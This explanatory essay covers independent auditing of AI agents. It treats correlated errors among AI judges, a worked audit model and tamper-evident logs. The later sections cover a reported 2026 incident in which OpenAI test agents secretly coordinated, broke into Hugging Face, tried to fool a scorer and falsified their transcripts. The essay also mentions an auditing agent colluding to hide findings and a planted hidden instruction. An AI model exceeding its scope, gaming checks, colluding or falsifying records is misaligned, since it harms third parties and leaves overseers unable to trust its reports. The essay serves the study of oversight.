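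Cov(M_A, M_B) = Pr(both miss) − p_A p_B

The covariance also equals the correlation, ρ, multiplied by the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Putting these together gives

Pr(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A)p_B(1 − p_B))

If the agent and the auditor each miss 10% of faults and their misses are uncorrelated, 1% of faults get past both. That share rises to about 5% at a correlation of 0.44, where the auditor catches about half of what the agent missed, and to 10% at perfect correlation, where the auditor catches none of it.

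A similar calculation shows how much a panel is worth. The average error of n independent reviewers has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If every pair of reviewers has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The panel is therefore as informative as a smaller number of independent reviewers:

effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand reviewers are worth less than two independent ones.

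### Nine judges worth about two votes

Ghanem and Al-Bander take their estimate of the correlation between different vendors' models from a panel of AI judges in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Kohli gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

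If nine judges are worth two votes, then 2 = 9/(1 + 8ρ), so 1 + 8ρ = 4.5 and ρ = 0.4375, or about 0.44. Kohli reports 2.18 votes and an average correlation of 0.391 for the main test, and 1.99 votes and 0.440 for another test in which the judges chose the better of two answers. Rounding to two votes therefore slightly overstates the correlation for the main test, but with a 10% miss rate it only raises the chance that two judges both miss from 4.5% to 4.9%.

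Voting added almost nothing to the panel's accuracy. The majority was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

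Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous sentences that the people also disagreed on. But on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

Choosing judges from different companies helped less than one would expect. Pairs from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, and pairs from different companies averaged 0.39. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the original nine.

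A much larger comparison by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, suggests a reason. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. A capable auditor from another company may therefore share many of a capable agent's remaining errors. A weaker auditor might share fewer, but it would also make more errors of its own.

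Other studies find a bigger difference between same-family and cross-family judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between judges of different families. Its 21 judge set-ups were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote got many of those wrong because the models that failed picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

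When models appear to share an error, the test itself may be at fault. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question on which every model gave the same answer but the official key had a different one, and it lists flawed questions among the possible causes. Auditors who compare models against an answer key have to check the key as well.

Judges also tend to favour work from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from four families on the same answers and found a preference of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. An auditor from the agent's family may therefore favour the agent's work as well as miss the same faults. But a reviewer from another family isn't necessarily better, as the mixed results with mathematics and programming problems showed.

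### Three audits of one agent

In the self-review, the purchasing agent writes a monthly statement about its own exceptions. It gets 0 on every scale.

In the internal audit, the company's audit team uses a second agent to repeat the matching. This agent runs on the same model family, reaches the data through the same connectors and reads logs that the provider controls. The audit is graded 1 for control, 0 for sharing and 1 for evidence. Its overall grade is 0, the same as for the self-review, although the company has paid for an audit team and a second agent.

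In the outside audit, the company hires a separate firm, which uses another vendor's model and an ordinary program that compares the three documents by fixed rules. The purchasing agent runs on secured hardware and signs each tool call into a log that an outside witness can vouch for. The grades are 2, 3 and 3, so the overall grade is 2.

Ghanem and Al-Bander consider four faults and calculate the chance that each audit catches and reports a fault that has got past the agent.

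| Fault | Self-review | Internal audit | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent suppress a warning | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| A duplicate invoice carries altered payee details | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| An operator rewrites the log of exceptions | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| The agent and the auditing agent secretly agree to hide a finding | No second agent | 0% | 77.3% |

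Several of these figures follow from the assumptions. The model gives self-review no credit. It also assumes that the last two faults leave nothing for an auditor to find unless the records reveal tampering, which explains the internal audit's zeros. The outside audit can't exceed 90% because the model assumes that a hired firm reports 90% of what it finds.

### Where the 5.9% comes from

The calculation borrows the beta factor, which Karl Fleming proposed in 1975 for backup safety systems. The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that are common-cause failures, in which the backup fails for the same reason. For a second agent of the same model family, Ghanem and Al-Bander set this share at 90%. They also assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches. The steps are these:

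1. Common causes make both agents miss 0.90 × 10% = 9% of all faults.
2. Each agent also misses a few of the remaining 91% independently. To bring its total to 10%, it must miss 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%, of them.
3. Both agents miss 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011², or about 9.01%, of all faults.
4. The purchasing agent misses 10% of faults, so the auditing agent also misses about 90.1% of those and catches 9.9%.
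5. The team reports 60% of these catches, and 0.6 × 9.9% is 5.9%.

If the common-cause share is between 80% and 95% and the team reports between 40% and 80% of what it catches, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out anything the human team finds through its own tests. The 5.9% is therefore not an estimate of how well internal audit departments perform.

Kohli's judge panel gives little support for a share as high as 90%, because the correlation between judges from the same company was about 0.44. With that correlation and the same 10% miss rate, the second agent would catch about half of the missed faults, and the internal audit would report about 30% of them. The comparison is rough, because the judges labelled sentences and each was a different model, whereas the purchasing agent and its auditor could run the same version with the same tools. A hidden instruction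 that fools one might well fool the other. Without a measurement, nobody knows whether the true figure is closer to 5.9% or 30%.

The outside audit's figures are also uncertain. Its 77.3% chance of catching a hidden instruction or a secret agreement assumes a common-cause share of 5%, the top of an engineering standard's range for diverse electronic equipment. The judge panel's results imply a share of about 46% for models from different vendors, which would lower that chance to 45.8%. The matching program settles the duplicate invoice but doesn't check for hidden instructions, so a share as low as 5% would have to come from combining several models, and Kohli's results give little reason to expect that.

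Ghanem and Al-Bander also used the model to ask what a company should pay for. An outside firm that runs the agent's own model family on tamper-evident records would catch 8.9% of faults in the worst of the four cases. An internal team that uses the outside audit's separate components and secured records would catch 51.6%. On these assumptions, hiring outsiders helps much less than changing what the auditor runs on. The size of the difference depends on the same two common-cause shares, 90% and 5%, which nobody has measured for auditing agents.

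### Records that reveal changes

A better auditor doesn't help if someone has erased the fault from the records. An agent's own transcript is weak evidence. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent's process writes the transcript to files that the agent's own tools can modify. The agent can't reach logs that the provider keeps, but the provider or an operator with access to the host machine can still rewrite them.

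A tamper-evident log makes changes visible, though it doesn't prevent them. The system signs each record and computes a fingerprint from it, a short string that changes if even one character of the record does. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, and combines the results again, until one fingerprint represents the whole log. An outside witness keeps a copy of this final fingerprint. If an operator deletes Monday's warning on Tuesday, the log no longer produces the fingerprint the witness received on Monday. The auditor can also check that each later version of the log only adds to the earlier one. Public logs of website certificates already work this way.

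The witness can't tell whether a record was true when it entered the log, so a provider could invent one, sign it and submit it. To prevent this, the agent can run in a protected part of a processor, which confirms what code is running and ties the signing key to that code. Records from any other program then lack a valid signature. Running the agent this way raises the score for evidence from 2 to 3.

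Even an evidence grade of 3 proves only that a particular program produced the record, not that the program behaved correctly, and it assumes that nobody has compromised the hardware. None of the four faults in the purchasing example requires a 3, so the model gives the same results with a 2. If inventing records were a fifth fault, every audit with an evidence grade below 3 would have a worst case of zero.

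Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend protecting only the records that the auditor's conclusion depends on, because signing and storing everything would also preserve a lot of personal data.

### Intact but incomplete

A record can be unaltered since the system wrote it and still leave out what the auditor needs. For example, the agent that omitted one of three messages from its log could have validly signed the other two.

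Omissions can also be unintentional. Joel Hillier, whose company Certisyn provides verification services, applied the three scales to the company's own published records, which covered 3,413 public web addresses. He excluded 82 of them because the company's program might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the program had stopped at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A fingerprint of those bytes would be correct, and the company could sign it and have it witnessed, but it would not cover the rest of the page.

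Checking the length of a record doesn't reliably reveal changes either. Of 298 pages whose fingerprints had changed between visits, 294 had the same number of bytes as before.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore adopted Hillier's proposal that each record that an audit relies on include a statement of its scope. The statement should show whether the observation finished, what set of items it came from, and which items it excluded and why. Without it, an auditor may draw conclusions only about what the record covers. For example, if the purchasing agent's log contains 900 matched invoices, the auditor can't conclude that all the company's invoices match without knowing how many the company received.

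The evidence grade excludes scope because the two can vary separately. Someone can tamper with a complete record, and a record can be incomplete even if the system that produced it is secured. An audit can therefore earn a 3 for evidence while most of the relevant events are missing, so a reader needs the statement of scope as well as the grade.

### Hard cases defeat unrelated reviewers

In the model, every correlated miss comes from a shared component, but reviewers with nothing in common also fail together when a case is hard. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs written independently from one specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

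People reviewing text show the same effect. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each sentence pair and estimated that they were worth about 5.8 independent votes on the main test. The sampling treated people as independent on any given pair, so the reduction came from some pairs being harder than others. The AI judges were still much more alike than the people, but even a perfect 3 for sharing wouldn't make reviewers independent.

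The cause of the correlation also determines whether a larger panel is worth paying for. If a shared component makes every reviewer miss certain faults, more reviewers of the same kind will never catch them. If faults differ in difficulty, each additional reviewer has some chance of catching what the others missed. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations of Ghanem and Al-Bander, showed that we can't distinguish these situations using data on pairs of reviewers. Both explanations can fit a 10% miss rate for one reviewer and a 4.94% joint miss rate for two. With nine reviewers, 4.64% of faults would escape under the shared-component explanation and 0.94% under the difficulty explanation.

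To find out which is right, researchers would have to plant known faults and count how often three or more reviewers miss the same one. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose such a study. Until someone runs it, their claim that one auditor with different components beats any number of similar ones rests on the model's assumption that similar auditors will all miss some of the same faults.

### Equal grades may not be equally good

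The weakest-link rule compares grades on different scales, but nothing guarantees that a 2 for control gives as much protection as a 2 for evidence. If someone split one level of a scale into two, the overall grade of some audits would change even though the audits themselves had not.

In the purchasing example, the overall grades rank two audits differently from their worst-case results. The internal team with separate components and secured records has grades of 1, 3 and 3, so its overall grade is 1. An outside firm with a 2 on every scale has an overall grade of 2. In the model, the internal team does better in the worst case, with 51.6% against the outside firm's 45.8%.

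Audits with the same overall grade can also have very different worst cases. A company whose audit scores 1 on every scale could raise control or sharing to 3 and still have a worst case of zero, because an operator could still rewrite the logs. Raising evidence to 3 instead would bring the worst case to 17.4%. The overall grade would stay at 1 after any of these changes.

Ghanem and Al-Bander compared the rule of taking the lowest grade with alternatives on all 64 possible combinations of grades. Taking the average made an audit look better than its modelled worst case in 92.2% of the combinations, and taking the lowest grade did so in 26.6%. Multiplying the three grades overstated in only 15.6%, but it understated more often. These results support rejecting the average, but they don't show that the lowest grade is the best alternative. The main practical advantage of using the lowest grade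 is that readers can see which scale to look at. Ghanem and Al-Bander also require auditors to publish all three grades, which solves most of the problem of reducing them to one.

The scales also ignore false alarms. An auditor that flagged every invoice would catch every fault, so it would get full marks for detection in the model. Toeda pointed out that an additional check can make matters worse. Suppose 1,000 invoices pass the first check and 20 of them are fraudulent. A second check with the same blind spot passes those 20. If it also wrongly rejects 100 sound invoices, the fraudulent share of approved invoices rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, and the company has paid for the second check and for sorting out the 100 wrong rejections. An audit report should therefore give the auditor's false alarm rate next to its detection rate, where these have been measured.

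### Audits that fail without an error message

A high grade also doesn't make an audit useful if the audit measures the wrong thing. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that a badly designed audit with a high grade produces only "well-attested irrelevance".

In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe five kinds of fault they found in their own audit, all of which produced plausible numbers. They were using two small open models to check five safety benchmarks, which are sets of questions that measure traits such as truthfulness or bias. They altered each question and compared the scores. Changing the formatting shouldn't affect the score, but changing what the question tests usually should.

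| What went wrong | How it misled |
|---|---|
| New labels for the answer options never reached the scoring program on two benchmarks | The model seemed unaffected by a change it had never seen |
| A program that extracted answers could read only 44% of them and counted the rest as wrong | Formatting seemed to affect the model when it affected the extraction |
| A scoring program counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice | A score of 99% looked like fairness but meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype |
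| The error calculation separated each original question from its altered version | The margin of error was unreliable |
| One measure covered benchmarks that call for opposite results | A change of zero could mean a fair model or a broken benchmark |

Li and colleagues introduced another scoring fault while repairing the first. The new program looked for two label words among the 50 words the model was most likely to write next. Usually neither word was there, so the program gave a default answer. This made the measured effect of formatting exactly zero, which falsely looked like an excellent result. They found the fault only by inspecting the probabilities behind the scores.

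They did not treat any of their ten combinations of model and benchmark as confirmed, partly because two of their six required checks were still only proposals, so no combination could have passed. One case study can't show how common such faults are, but they aren't unique to this audit. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) lists 15 ways the testing process can distort results in cybersecurity benchmarks.

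None of the five faults came from a conflict of interest, a shared model or an altered record. An auditor with a 3 on every scale could have made all of them. Signed logs would have preserved the wrong numbers, and a second auditor who reran the same code would have reproduced them. Li and colleagues therefore ask auditors to publish a history of the faults they found in their own audit, including, for each fault, the original wrong result, how they discovered the fault, and how much the result changed after the repair.

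## Outside investigators at an AI company

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Three outside researchers investigated the agents that summer: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Along with their findings, the researchers published a long account of what had gone wrong in their own work. The agents had no say in what the researchers read or published, but OpenAI did, even though its own conduct was partly at issue.

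### A test with impossible tasks

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, trace the attack to impossible tasks. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use one specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. In some of the programs, the specified weakness doesn't allow a break-in. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work in isolation, but found they could leave one another messages in a service meant for installing software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

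Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce any flag without solving the task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

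### What OpenAI granted

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had just proposed that independent researchers investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the company's investigation. They would examine the motives behind the misbehaviour and how training had produced them. METR's 29 July agreement with OpenAI covered the motives but not how training had produced them. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well OpenAI had investigated, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

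The seven remaining questions concerned the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It planned for two days at its offices and later extended this to six days over three visits. The investigators could request records but not retrieve them. They couldn't question the internal model that ran about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

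METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it values at roughly $400,000.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it sent comments or redactions on drafts four times. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text mentions it. Readers who trust the investigators therefore know that they aren't missing a major finding.

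Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### The first selection of records

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. Its staff had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators didn't know how many relevant agents were missing from the set.

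To estimate how much of the relevant activity their first selection of transcripts contained, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three. That sample is too small for a precise estimate, since three out of 15 is compatible with a true share from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, the first selection contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

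On 3 August the investigators asked for broader records but offered to go ahead without them if the report described the gap. OpenAI accepted that offer, but nine days later it invited them back to study 1,196 transcripts, selected because they mentioned the message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators matched 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author. They estimate that their final set of about 1,300 transcripts covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

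The new records changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If they had published after the two days originally planned, the report would have left this out.

### Transcripts the agents had falsified

At least 96 transcripts, or just over 7%, contain false entries. In some, the agent appears to run one command but runs another. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests, such as an output that read "SPOOFTEST". A skilful forgery would be harder to notice, but the investigators doubt that they missed one, because they would expect to see some intermediate attempts as well.

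The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access that might have let them edit messages. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and fail, but they had no transcripts from the days just before 20 July.

### Inferring motives from reasoning

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and less to steal answers. Their most direct evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read these agents' reasoning and tag every motive it found.

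| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two motives, so the tags don't show which mattered more. GPT-5.6 Sol also chose a main motive for each agent, which was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate because an agent might want records of other attempts to learn about the scorer.

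An agent's written reasoning about its aims is a self-claim, but there is some reason to believe it here. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, which they seem to have assumed the scorer wouldn't read. They also weren't answering an investigator who might want to hear a particular explanation.

The choice of analyst is harder to defend. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run about 5% of the agents in the incident. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it temporary diagnostics. The analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem,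 because other agents had approved the change.

The analysts made ordinary mistakes too. One overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, too much for three people to check in the time they had. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation*, a reader asked whether OpenAI would have let the investigators use another company's model. Having such a model relabel the same 100 agents would be a useful check, though the model might make some of the same errors.

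### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, 26 August. The two reports agree on the broad course of events but differ in coverage and on two findings.

| Matter | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Almost entirely 7–13 July | May to July, and the response |
| Main aim of the attack | Learning how the scorer worked | Finding solutions to the tasks |
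| Tampering | False entries in at least 96 transcripts | No observed attempt affected the logs that its graders or monitors see |
| Attempts to deceive people | Rare | Little evidence |
| Causes in training | Outside the agreed scope | Cheating and unauthorised probing increased during training |

The remedy depends on which account of the motive is right. If agents only wanted the answers, OpenAI could fix much of the problem by making the answers inaccessible. If they wanted to fool the scorer, they would still have a reason to tamper with the test.

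Both statements about tampering could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read logs other than the transcripts it gave the investigators. In that case, the investigators worked from less reliable records than OpenAI's own monitors use. An outside auditor should therefore ask which records the company itself relies on.

Redwood's publication, Greenblatt (2026), summarises the joint report under the same title, so it isn't a third account. Neither of the two original reports was a check on the other. OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its own report, but Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's text before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

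Some of those claims reflect badly on the company. OpenAI discloses that on 27 June its staff linked a security alert to agents using the software service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs, and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. Incident-response leaders had not understood the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is mainly about these missed warnings.

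Other claims reflect better on OpenAI. Based on preliminary experiments, it reports that the instructions and software around its commercial products can make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This may well be true, but the outside investigation didn't cover safeguards. Readers also can't compare OpenAI's account of the agents' motives with the agents' own words, because its report quotes almost none of their reasoning, as *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains.

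### Independence from the developer

An AI developer can choose which records an auditor sees, limit the auditor's questions, withhold the model and decide whether the auditor comes back, even if the audited system has no influence over the auditor. Of Ghanem and Al-Bander's three scales, this mostly concerns control, although the developer may also be able to alter the evidence.

METR has depended on a developer's word before. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the test results in its 2025 review of GPT-5 were not misleading. Such answers can clear up real uncertainty when the company is honest, but a company could also use them to mislead the auditor.

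One reader in the LessWrong discussion argued that nobody should call the Hugging Face investigation independent, because OpenAI could redact the text and refuse future access. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after accidents. Another reader thought the report had many limits but was much better than the company's account alone. The results support the second view, since the outsiders found altered transcripts and a different main motive. But they got the records that revealed the tampering only because OpenAI chose to provide them.

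### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from another industry. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a reform of environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there were required to have outside auditors measure their pollution, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

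The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers changed the arrangement in several ways at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technical staff then re-measured a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors.

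Factories in the reformed group also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

Nothing suggests that METR misreported its findings as Gujarat's auditors did. But the Gujarat case shows that auditors can give different answers when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays them. AI developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors. Findings can also be re-checked, since OpenAI repeated METR's tracing of messages to transcripts. A third party could do the same with a random sample of any audit's findings.

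Other conditions are harder to reproduce. A pollution auditor can put an instrument in the chimney, but METR had to ask OpenAI for transcripts. Even an honest auditor with the first selection of records could have missed the tampering. Gujarat also had a numerical limit for particulates and a regulator that could punish factories for exceeding it, whereas there is no comparable limit on how often an agent may falsify its transcript.

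### Levels of assurance and a board to set standards

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues rank audits in four assurance levels by how little the auditor has to take on trust. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems, through audits with more time and broader access, to continuous verification. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

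The Hugging Face investigation most resembles the first level, though it was not a full audit. The investigators spent six days on site, with a scope that OpenAI had agreed to. They went further than the first level in one respect, by measuring how complete the company's selection of records was, and found its completeness poor. An auditor at any level could do this with a separate list of events to sample from.

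Each auditor currently negotiates these matters with each developer. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim and colleagues argue that publishing more standards could make things worse, because companies would face many inconsistent ones and could ignore them. They propose a permanent board that would develop audit methods and revise them as the technology changes. After the Enron scandal, the United States created a similar board for company audits, which sets rules for auditors and inspects their work.

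A board could settle several questions that arose at OpenAI. It could require auditors to report what share of the relevant records they saw, limit the grounds for redaction, and decide whether a model involved in an incident may analyse that incident. It would have to draw much of its expertise from the companies and auditors it supervised, so it would need protection against their influence. A slow board could also hold auditors to methods that no longer worked on newer models.

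### Laws and promises

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A legal duty prevents the developer from opting out of an audit. But if the developer still chose and paid the auditor, it would have the same power over the auditor that Gujarat's factories had over theirs. Annual audits also can't replace investigations after an incident, since agents can do serious damage within a few days and records may disappear long before the next audit.

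Assigning auditors at random would require a list like California's auditor registry, and a registry can also help a regulator exclude auditors who perform badly. But being listed doesn't give an auditor access to a company's records.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with evaluations of individual models. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to use qualified independent outside evaluators for models that may pose systemic risks. The two main exceptions are when the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, and when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, such as through a public call lasting 20 working days, but could not appoint any. If the search fails, the developer must allow for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

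In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to have embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. They might notice problems that a later investigation could not. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI in June, for example, could have questioned the decision to let the test continue after the first alert. But the evaluator would have needed the right to see such alerts and to report concerns outside the company. People who spend months among a developer's staff may also come to share their assumptions. And because the promises are voluntary, the companies can withdraw them.

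### The case for leaving it to insiders

Insiders usually understand the evidence better than outsiders do. The investigators at first thought that "PHASEONE" on the message board meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They relied on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers to understand how the company had assembled the records. OpenAI could also search millions of transcripts from training and testing, which is how it found that the agents' bad habits had grown during training. An outside team would make more mistakes without such help, and can accept it while still deciding for itself which records to request and what to conclude.

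Outside access also creates security risks. The transcripts in this case contained working attack methods, stolen credentials and details of how OpenAI trains its models. Every additional reader could leak them, by accident or on purpose, and the deeper access that Casper and colleagues recommend would increase that risk.

Working on the company's premises reduces this risk but can make the audit worse in some ways. After Wijk and colleagues left OpenAI's offices, they could no longer look things up. They included one anecdote without confirming how it ended, and lost track of which agent had written one of the passages they paraphrased. A secure room that auditors could return to while writing would avoid much of this, provided the company couldn't deny them access because it disliked a draft.

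The shortage of qualified auditors may be the hardest problem. If only a few teams can do the work, there are few to choose from at random, and a developer can plausibly claim that nobody suitable was available. The shortage also pushes auditors towards using AI for the analysis. OpenAI helped the investigators by raising their models' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. That made the reading much faster, but still only three people could judge whether the models had read correctly.
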